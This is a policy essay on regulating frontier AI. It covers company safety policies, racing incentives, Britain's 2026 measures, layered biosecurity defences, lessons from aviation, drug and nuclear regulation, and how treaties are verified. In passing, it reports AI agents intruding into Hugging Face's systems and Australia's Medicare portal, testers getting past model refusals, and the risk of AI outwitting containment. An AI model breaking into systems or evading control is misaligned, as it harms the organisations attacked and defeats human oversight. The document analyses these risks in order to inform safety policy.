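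On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR was then partway through the assessment that found Anthropic was speeding up its AI development. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to build AI that improves itself.

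### What companies do better, and what competition does to them

Company policies are still useful, because developers can act on a danger long before a legislature agrees on how to define it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. A developer can also intervene during training, when a regulator may not know that the model exists. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify which tests and protections future models will need, so a legislator who tried to write them into law would probably get them wrong.

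Better knowledge does not solve the problem of competition. Suppose two developers could each delay a new model by three months to add protections. If both wait, each loses £1 billion in sales. If only one waits, it loses £5 billion as customers leave, and its rival gains £4 billion. Each unprotected release also costs both companies an expected £1 billion, because a disaster would turn the public against the whole industry. The table shows the result for one company.

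| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | −£1 billion | −£6 billion |
| Company releases | +£3 billion | −£2 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company is £4 billion better off if it releases. Both therefore release, and each loses £2 billion when it could have lost only £1 billion. This can happen even if neither is ignorant or reckless. A fine of more than £4 billion for skipping the protections would make waiting the better choice for both. The highest European fine for a developer with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, which would not be enough.

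The companies could stop racing each other without a law if each promised to wait as long as the other did, and Anthropic has attempted this with its promises about rivals. But each company would need to be able to check the other's internal work, and the arrangement becomes more fragile with every additional competitor. The pressure to race is also weaker where customers pay more for safety, as some hospitals and banks might.

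Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. It does not offer its own policy as a substitute for regulation.

### Protecting society instead of controlling models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, have less confidence in any kind of control. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work and tend to be careful where mistakes are dangerous.

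Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A salesman and a fraudster may ask for the same persuasive email, and the model often lacks the context to distinguish them. Email services and web browsers have more context and have been blocking fraud for years, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences there.

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose trying to restrict powerful models to a few organisations, because such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and a single leak leaves a society that depends on them exposed. Patched software protects a hospital whether the attacker uses a leaked model, a foreign model or no AI at all. They call this approach resilience. It is compatible with legislation, and they support measures such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

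Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people often adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, as doctors who consult chatbots do. Attackers have even less reason to wait. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems even though Hugging Face had not adopted them. Slow adoption may prevent many accidents in hospitals, but it does little to stop attacks from outside.

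In a joint article in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and some of these critics agreed that AI able to match people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of the dispute is therefore about when such AI will arrive. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic counts against a slow timetable for inventing it, though Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that systems take longer to put to use than to invent.

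Resilience also suits some dangers better than others. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of computers overnight. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but they still received authorisation almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. It is harder still to identify a public defence against an AI system that outwits the people trying to contain it.

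### Britain's package of October 2026

The British government's measures of 12 October 2026 rely heavily on resilience. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), promised to legislate where necessary but added that "we won't look to law alone". He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. It created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

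The most concrete measure was to use frontier models to find weaknesses in government computers before attackers do. Two pilots had already found and dealt with more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reported that a central monitoring service had also helped cut the time taken to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight.

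That is a large improvement. If attackers had a 2% chance each day of exploiting a weakness, they would have a 64% chance of doing so within 50 days but only 15% within eight. If AI then made the attackers five times as likely to succeed each day, their chance within eight days would rise to 57%, and the government would lose most of that gain. Public defences therefore need to keep improving as attackers get better models.

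Other parts of the package were still at the planning stage. The government said it would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which might spread faster than other emergencies. It would also consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal with loss of control and the reporting of near misses. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that a reporting duty would have little effect unless organisations also monitored their agents. She cited an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to come to light.

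Narayan also told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but he had no power to make them comply. He announced that the AI Security Institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had previously blocked access for testers outside the United States, so a foreign government could stop this testing, which is one of Britain's defences.

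### Five barriers to a biological attack

Company policies and public defences both matter in guarding against biological misuse, because an attacker has to get past several barriers run by different people. Only some of those barriers are compulsory.

| Barrier | How it protects people | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | The model or a filter withholds dangerous help | The EU requires developers of the largest models to reduce the risk; California makes large developers follow their own published frameworks; Britain has no specific duty |
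| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers check the customer and the genetic material ordered | British guidance of 2024 is voluntary; an American framework of that year relied on conditions attached to federal research money |
| Laboratory skill | Practical work defeats most beginners | Nothing can require it, though Britain and the United States control the possession of listed pathogens |
| Detection | Doctors and laboratories notice an outbreak early | Doctors in England must report suspected cases of certain diseases |
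| Medical response | Isolation, treatment and vaccines limit deaths | British health bodies must plan for emergencies, but no law can guarantee a vaccine |

Refusals are the barrier that AI companies control, but skilled testers have got past them, and users can train them out of an open-weight model. The fourth and fifth barriers still help when the first three have failed. If infections double every five days, noticing an outbreak ten days sooner means doctors start with a quarter as many cases.

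The best evidence on laboratory skill comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what novices could do with the first barrier largely removed.

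The participants worked alone. Their only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, in using language models. They attempted tasks that together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

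The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate more often than it would detect one.

The results showed signs that AI helped modestly. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Participants in both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

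The trial is good evidence that AI models with high scores on written biology tests did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about the end of 2026, because models have improved a great deal since the trial. The internet group's result is also some cause for concern, since about one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI, though in a laboratory that already had the equipment and materials an attacker would have to obtain.

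### What gets through several layers

Suppose an attack has to pass three barriers, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack that has passed one barrier is no more likely than any other to pass the next, and the share that gets through all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Three mediocre barriers together stop 99.9% of attacks.

Now suppose that in 2% of cases something makes all three fail together, and that they fail independently in the other 98%. The share that gets through is

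0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as many. Nearly all the danger now comes from the shared failure, and this changes which improvements are worth paying for.

| Change | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Halve each barrier's independent misses, to 5% | 2.0% |
| Add a fourth barrier with the same shared weakness | 2.0% |
| Halve the shared failures, to 1% | 1.1% |
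| Add a fourth barrier, missing 10%, that fails independently of the rest | 0.2% |

Several defences against biological threats could fail for the same reason. Screening, detection and treatment all work best against known diseases, so a new pathogen would weaken all three. A skilled attacker is more likely than an unskilled one to get past every barrier. If a DNA supplier and a health agency relied on the same AI model to spot danger, both could miss the same threat.

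The arithmetic also makes it odd to look for a single main safeguard, meaning the one whose removal would do the most harm. If three independent barriers each stop 90% of attacks, removing any one lets ten times as many through, so none is the main safeguard. Removing a barrier matters more if it is much stronger than the others, and in 2025 laboratory skill may have been the strongest barrier against novices. Legislatures did not create that barrier and cannot stop AI from eroding it. If better models raised the share of novices who succeed from 6% to 30%, five times as many attacks would get through unless someone strengthened the other barriers.

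Legislation, unlike a company policy or voluntary code, can require developers to filter requests, suppliers to check orders and health agencies to watch for outbreaks. It works best when these safeguards use different methods from one another. If a regulator approved all three using the same faulty test, they could all fail together.

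## What safety regulation has saved and cost in other industries

Airlines have worked under several compulsory safeguards for decades. A regulator certifies each aircraft design, pilots need licences, and investigators examine every major crash. Supporters of AI regulation often cite aviation's safety record. Opponents cite medicines and nuclear power, where they think strict rules have caused deaths by keeping useful technology from people. Judging either claim requires an estimate of what would have happened without the rules.

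### Aviation

Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated a passenger's risk of dying on a single commercial flight. The worldwide figures below come from Fortune (2025) and MIT News.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
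| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026). If flying had been as risky as it was in 1968–77, about 14,000 of them would have died. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board in 2025.

Regulation explains only part of the difference. Engines and navigation also improved, and airlines have a strong reason to avoid crashes because crashes kill their own customers. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* puts the 2025 rate for the newest generation of airliners at 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, about a third of the previous generation's rate. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. Even if regulation accounted for only a tenth of the improvement since the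 1970s, it would save about 1,400 lives a year.

Some of the technology also became standard because the law required it. After two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people, Congress made airliners carry equipment that warns pilots of an impending collision, so airlines could no longer leave it out to save money.

Accident investigation is probably the part of aviation's safety system that AI lacks most. In the United States, crash investigators do not work for the agency that certifies aircraft, since that agency may have contributed to the crash. They have a legal right to the wreckage and flight recorders, and regulators can order every airline to correct a defect the investigators find. Investigations need to be prompt, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports airlines' concern that late ones are holding back improvements.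 By contrast, when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose which dates they could examine.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate for their effect on handling. MCAS could push the nose down without a pilot's command, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, false readings triggered it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

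The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Congress requires the FAA to leave part of the certification work to manufacturers, according to Good Morning America. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) describes cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA did not alert it to possible safety problems, and in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator, but Boeing did not tell the FAA and was not required to, according to Business Jet Traveler.

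The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees. They were also troubled that the aircraft had apparently complied with the FAA's rules. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft was "compliant and not safe, and people died".

An AI regulator would depend on developers even more than the FAA depended on Boeing, because nobody can work out what a model will do by reading its weights, while an FAA engineer with the right documents can work out what happens when a sensor fails. A law that lets developers check their own models therefore needs to make them hand over unfavourable test results, a duty Boeing did not have.

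The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a poor argument for having no regulator. Boeing was cutting costs and hurrying to compete with Airbus, and would have been under the same pressure without the FAA. Having more than one regulator also helped. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe from 1957, caused severe deformities in about 10,000 babies worldwide. American law already required companies to show that a new drug was safe, though not that it worked. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept thalidomide off the American market because she thought the tests were inadequate.

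But companies could still give unapproved drugs to doctors for research, with almost no supervision. Doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way, and about 20,000 patients took the drug. Ten women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities, according to the political scientist David Seidman in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*.

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove a drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the time limit on the FDA's reviews and gave the agency control over tests on people. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites two drug researchers who believe the new law would not have kept thalidomide off the market either. Even if they are right, the ten American cases came from loosely supervised testing, which the new law did restrict. An AI law that applied only when a company released a model would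 leave a similar gap in the oversight of testing.

### What the drug law cost

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to work out how much of this fall the 1962 drug law caused. He built a model on figures from before the law that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

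Patients would have lost little if the missing drugs had been useless. Peltzman reasoned that if many older drugs had been useless, their sales should have dropped within a few years of launch as doctors gained experience with them. Sales barely dropped. He estimated that the law cost patients $300–400 million a year in lost benefits from new drugs and another $50 million in higher prices. It saved them at most $100–150 million that they would have spent on ineffective drugs. By his estimates, the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

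Peltzman's evidence that quality did not improve is weaker than the rest. He also used a guide in which the American Medical Association assessed drugs. By his reading, the association judged 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. He found this suggestive but gave it little weight, because the waste had shrunk only in proportion to the benefits from new drugs. His calculation also left out safety, which he treated separately. Seidman reports that, on safety, Peltzman suggested Americans would probably be better off risking more disasters like thalidomide in return for faster breakthroughs.

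The economist Henry Grabowski objected in 1976 that Peltzman's model did not properly account for scientists running out of easy discoveries, and so overstated the law's cost by an unknown amount. Prescription sales are also a doubtful measure of what a drug is worth to patients, since doctors choose the drug and insurers often pay for it. The FDA might well have become stricter after thalidomide even if Congress had done nothing.

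Britain offers a rough comparison because it did not formally require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many as Britain in 1966–71. Grabowski concluded that regulation was one of the main causes of the American decline, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

The FDA responded to such criticism by saying that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady, but it could not settle which drugs were important. According to Grabowski, its total for 1961 ranged from 2 to 15 in four counts between 1971 and 1974. FDA officials later accepted that some drugs had been slow to reach patients. Seidman reports that the agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, a period when a single sceptical official was able to block them.

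### Lives lost to delay and to unsafe drugs

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees so it could hire more reviewers and decide faster. Economists later estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost no more than about 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe.

The painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, makes that upper limit look too low. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If one in ten of those patients died ten years early, the loss from Vioxx alone was 88,000 to 140,000 years of life. If one in three did, the loss was more than 290,000 years, which could cancel the whole gain from faster approval. But the FDA might have approved Vioxx even after a slower review,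 because some side effects appear only after many people have taken a drug.

The right amount of caution also depends on how severe a patient's disease is. The FDA's usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a trial will make an ineffective drug look effective. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates that the best limit would be 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but 1.2% for prostate cancer. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator should accept more doubt about a system that helps dying patients than about one that writes advertisements.

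Delay can also come from a shortage of reviewers, which a government can correct without lowering its standards. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents a 2015 Chinese reform, which aimed to clear a backlog of drug applications and shorten waiting times, as a case of better regulation promoting innovation. Deadlines alone are riskier, because reviewers under deadline pressure make more mistakes, as Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter found. He says in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could at least quadruple the error.

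### Nuclear power

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and UN agencies projected in 2005 that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the Japanese government attributed one death to radiation, but more than 2,000 people died from the strain of evacuation. According to the research site Our World in Data, coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution.

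A low death toll from nuclear power could mean either that strict rules have worked or that they were stricter than necessary. Chernobyl is some evidence that they worked, since the Soviet reactor lacked the full containment building that Western regulators expected. But rules that discourage nuclear power can kill people if coal takes its place. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels.

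Germany closed eight reactors after the Fukushima accident and later shut down the rest. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that fossil fuels, mainly coal, had replaced much of the lost power and that the extra pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. The phase-out was a political decision, not a safety standard. In the United States, slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also discouraged new reactors, so regulation accounts for only part of the deaths from coal there.

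Anyone proposing an AI rule should therefore ask what people would use in place of the AI it restricts. If a rule keeps robotaxis off the road, passengers are left with human drivers, who may be more dangerous. The comparison with coal is much weaker for a rule that delays superintelligence, because people would still have the AI they already use.

### Capture and false reassurance

Both the FAA and the FDA have faced pressure from industry, but the FDA was also under pressure to refuse approvals. Its commissioner in the 1970s, Alexander Schmidt, could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. So a regulator doesn't necessarily end up siding with industry. The outcome depends partly on who complains, and patients who would have benefited from a drug that isn't available usually don't know it.

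Regulatory capture is a serious danger with frontier AI, because there are only a few developers, they employ many of the leading experts, and governments want them to beat foreign rivals. But without a regulator, the developers would judge their own models. Legislators can reduce the danger by separating investigators from the officials who approve models and by making developers disclose unfavourable results. A fee set by law could pay for reviewers without letting companies choose them. In the MAX case, the House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records, so outsiders could at least find out how the regulator had failed.

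A weak official test could also do harm by making people careless. Suppose hospitals' own checks catch half of the dangerous faults in AI systems, and the government introduces a test that catches 60%. If hospitals keep checking and the two methods fail independently, only 20% of faults get through. If hospitals rely on the certificate and stop checking, 40% get through, which is still fewer than the original 50%. But if they stop checking and the official test catches only 30%, 70% get through and patients are worse off than before. A regulator should therefore say which dangers it has tested for. The AI Security Institute avoids the problem by refusing to call any system safe.

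### What AI rules cost

The best-known estimates of what AI rules cost companies are for the European Union's high-risk tier. In 2021 the European Commission, drawing on a study it had paid for, estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. Together, these costs are between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

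The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It assumed that the law would add 17% to spending on AI. Researchers who had worked on the European Commission's study replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. The think tank's total is therefore much too high, though the Commission also had an interest in making its proposal look cheap.

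By November 2025 the European Commission was arguing for simpler rules. It estimated that changes to its digital laws would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers changes to data and cybersecurity rules, so changes to the AI Act account for only part of it.

For frontier developers, by contrast, a safety team and outside tests cost much the same whatever the company's size. If they cost $20 million a year, a developer at California's revenue threshold of $500 million would spend 4% of its revenue on them, while one with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04%. A revenue threshold exempts smaller companies, for which these costs would take an even larger share of revenue.

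Delaying a new model could harm the public more than compliance costs the developers, but the harm depends on how much better the model is than the one people already have. Suppose a new model would prevent 10,000 more deaths a year than its predecessor. During a three-month review, 2,500 people would die whom the new model would have saved. If the danger is a disaster that would kill a million people, the review is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.25 percentage points. If the disaster would kill only 1,000, even a review that was certain to prevent it would not justify the delay.

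### How far the comparison with AI holds

Unlike an airline crash, an AI disaster might kill mostly people who were never the company's customers, which favours stronger law.

Aviation became safer partly by learning from fatal crashes, and passengers in 1968–77 faced 39 times the risk of those in 2018–22. Learning that way would be unacceptable for engineered pandemics or loss of control of AI, because there may be no second try. But without past disasters to learn from, legislators are more likely to require the wrong precautions, so they should be more willing to revise the law.

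The speed of change in AI weakens the case for detailed rules. Boeing spent about five years getting the 737 MAX certified, and a list of required AI tests might be useless much sooner than that. Giving a regulator the power to update its requirements would reduce this problem, but companies would find it harder to know what they legally had to do.

General-purpose models also fit badly into an approval system like the one for drugs. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions and can compare its benefits with its side effects in patients who have them. Nobody can do that for every use of a model that writes software, gives medical advice and plans holidays. This is a reason to base approval of the model itself only on a few catastrophic dangers, and to leave ordinary uses to the regulators of hospitals, roads and other sectors.

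The lack of agreed tests is a reason not to rely on a single yes-or-no decision. Grabowski suggested letting selected doctors use a new drug early and report the results before the FDA allowed general use. He warned that this would shorten delays only if the FDA also required less evidence at the start. An AI developer could similarly release a model first to a small group of monitored users and then more widely. This works only while the developer can withdraw the model, so checks on open-weight models have to come before the weights are published.

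## Rival countries and the limits of national law

Checks before release protect people only if the regulator has power over the developer, and most frontier developers are in the United States or China. A British regulator could fine a company for selling an unapproved model to British hospitals, and ultimately bar it from the British market. But the regulator couldn't send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou, and might not know that a model was being trained there. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American owner could move the work elsewhere.

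### What Britain can do with its market

A foreign developer may change its behaviour to keep British customers, but not if doing so would cost more than those customers are worth to it. Suppose a developer earns £40 billion a year, spread across the world in proportion to economic output. Britain produces about 3% of that output, so British customers would bring in about £1.3 billion. If a British rule cost the company £3 billion a year by delaying its models everywhere, the company would do better to leave Britain. The European Union would bring in about £7 billion, so the company would obey the same rule there. Britain could gain more influence by adopting common rules with the EU, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia. Together they produce about 30% of world output.

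Companies can obey many rules more cheaply by complying in Britain alone, for instance by adding a filter for British users. That may protect patients from bad advice, but it doesn't change how the company trains or contains the model abroad. An AI agent can also attack a country where nobody sells it. A sales ban would probably not have kept OpenAI's agent out of Australia's Medicare portal. In November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said the speed and nature of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

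Britain also depends on other governments for access to good models. When the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest frontier models in June, it ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. A British hospital that relied on one of them to find flaws in its software would have lost access, and British officials would have had no say in the decision.

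No government can cut off access to copies of open-weight models that people already have. A British law could make websites remove the files and forbid businesses to use them, which would keep a dangerous model out of most hospitals but not away from criminals. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than the leading American ones and by some measures just as capable. China's president, Xi Jinping, has promoted his country as a pioneer of open-source AI, so the supply of Chinese open-weight models is likely to continue.

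### Chips and data centres

Governments can control computing power more easily than software, because somebody has to make the chips, ship them and power them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. The United States has used its influence over this supply chain to limit what China can buy. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced one that Chinese companies can get under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In mid-November the Commerce Department also restricted China's access to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

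These controls can slow a rival down without making it more careful. They may also become less effective over time by encouraging the rival to make its own chips. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Once China can make equivalent chips, the United States will lose its leverage.

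Britain has little control over the chip supply. It can regulate data centres within its borders. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover them, but it concerns their resistance to attack rather than the safety of the models trained in them.

### The race as a game

Many opponents of strict national rules argue that a careful country will lose to a careless one. According to the Center for American Progress, Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause." Competition between countries resembles competition between companies, except that a country must also consider whether a disaster would destroy it.

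Suppose two rival countries each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or proceed cautiously. If only one races, it gains 10 units and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. But each country that races adds to the risk of a disaster in which both would lose 100 units each. The table shows one country's expected result at two levels of added risk.

| Risk added by each racer | Country's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
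|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Caution | 0 | −12 |
| 2% | Race | +8 | −4 |
| 20% | Caution | 0 | −30 |
| 20% | Race | −10 | −40 |

When the added risk is 2%, the country is 8 units better off racing, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both race and each ends up with −4 instead of the 0 it would get if both were cautious. A country that is cautious while its rival races does worst, because it falls behind and still faces the danger its rival creates. When the added risk is 20%, each country is 10 units better off being cautious, whatever its rival does, so neither needs a treaty to restrain it.

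In general, racing pays when

*V* > *r* × *L*,

where *V* is what a country gains by racing (by pulling ahead or by not falling behind), *r* is the risk of disaster that its own racing adds and *L* is what the disaster would cost it. With these numbers, the decision changes at a risk of 10%.

The result is different if one reckless country creates as much danger as two. At a risk of 20%, a country whose rival races then gets −30 by being cautious and −20 by racing too. It still prefers caution if its rival is cautious. Each country will therefore hold back only if it can be sure the other will. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, seems to see the matter this way. Lord Hunt told the House of Lords that Hassabis had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit.

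The extreme case is a hypothetical button on Mars, which Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, described in evidence to what was then the Science and Technology Committee in January 2023. The button is labelled as giving dominance, but pressing it kills everyone, so *r* is 100%. If every country knows this, none has a reason to race for the button. But a country that knows this still has to worry about one that believes the label.

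The main difficulty with applying Cohen's argument to AI is that governments disagree about what the button does. Castillo and Chan report that in September President Trump dismissed calls to slow AI down by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins." Suppose one government puts the added risk at 20% and its rival puts it at 2%. The rival will race. If one racer is enough to create the whole danger, the worried government will then do better to race too, even though it believes the race may kill its own people.

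Governments can also agree about the risk but disagree about how bad losing would be. If falling behind is a hundredth as bad as the disaster, instead of a tenth, racing stops being worthwhile once the risk reaches 1%. A government that thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction will accept almost any risk to avoid defeat. So better evidence about the danger would help, but it might not be enough unless rivals also became less afraid of each other.

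### What made weapons treaties verifiable

Lord Hunt pointed out in the same debate that countries have reached agreements in worse times. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to nuclear disarmament in the 1980s, and nearly every country has since ratified a ban on chemical weapons. Another peer, who had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, replied that a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable. Past weapons treaties give both views some support, because inspectors have been able to check some kinds of weapon much better than others.

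Making a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and easy to measure. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, inspectors account for this material at sites that countries declare. They missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War because it was largely outside those sites, and many countries have since accepted wider inspections.

Chemical weapons are harder to police, since ordinary factories handle many of the ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this by listing dangerous chemicals and sending inspectors to plants that handle them. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013, kept some of its weapons and killed dozens of people with sarin in 2017.

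The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectors. A laboratory can regrow a stockpile from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its secret programme, which was partly exposed after an anthrax leak in 1979 killed at least 66 people. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, partly because it doubted that they would catch cheats and feared that they would expose its companies' secrets.

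| Weapon | What inspectors can check | How countries can cheat | What AI has in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Quantities of uranium and plutonium | Undeclared sites | Needs scarce chips and large sites |
| Chemical | Stockpiles and plants handling listed chemicals | Hidden stocks, or misuse of ordinary factories | Uses the same equipment for harmless and dangerous work |
| Biological | Nothing, as no inspectorate exists | Small samples and ordinary laboratories | Easy to copy and hide once made |

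Training a frontier model is closest to the nuclear case. Performing 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, each running at 40% of a top speed of a thousand trillion operations a second. The chips and their cooling would use about 45 megawatts, as much electricity as 145,000 British homes. Satellites and power companies could detect such a site. But if better algorithms cut the computation tenfold, 3,200 chips in an ordinary industrial building would be enough.

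Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, because a data centre used to train a model looks much like one used to run a model for customers. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, which inspectors could compare with the company's account of its work. That might reveal a forbidden training run without exposing all of the company's secrets. It would not work on hidden chips, and countries would need to trust that nobody had tampered with the recording.

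A simpler idea is to limit electricity. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each can build. Governments could check this fairly easily, but existing sites would leave both countries with plenty of capacity to continue training. A one-gigawatt site could hold about 700,000 of the chips in the example and finish the same training run in about four days.

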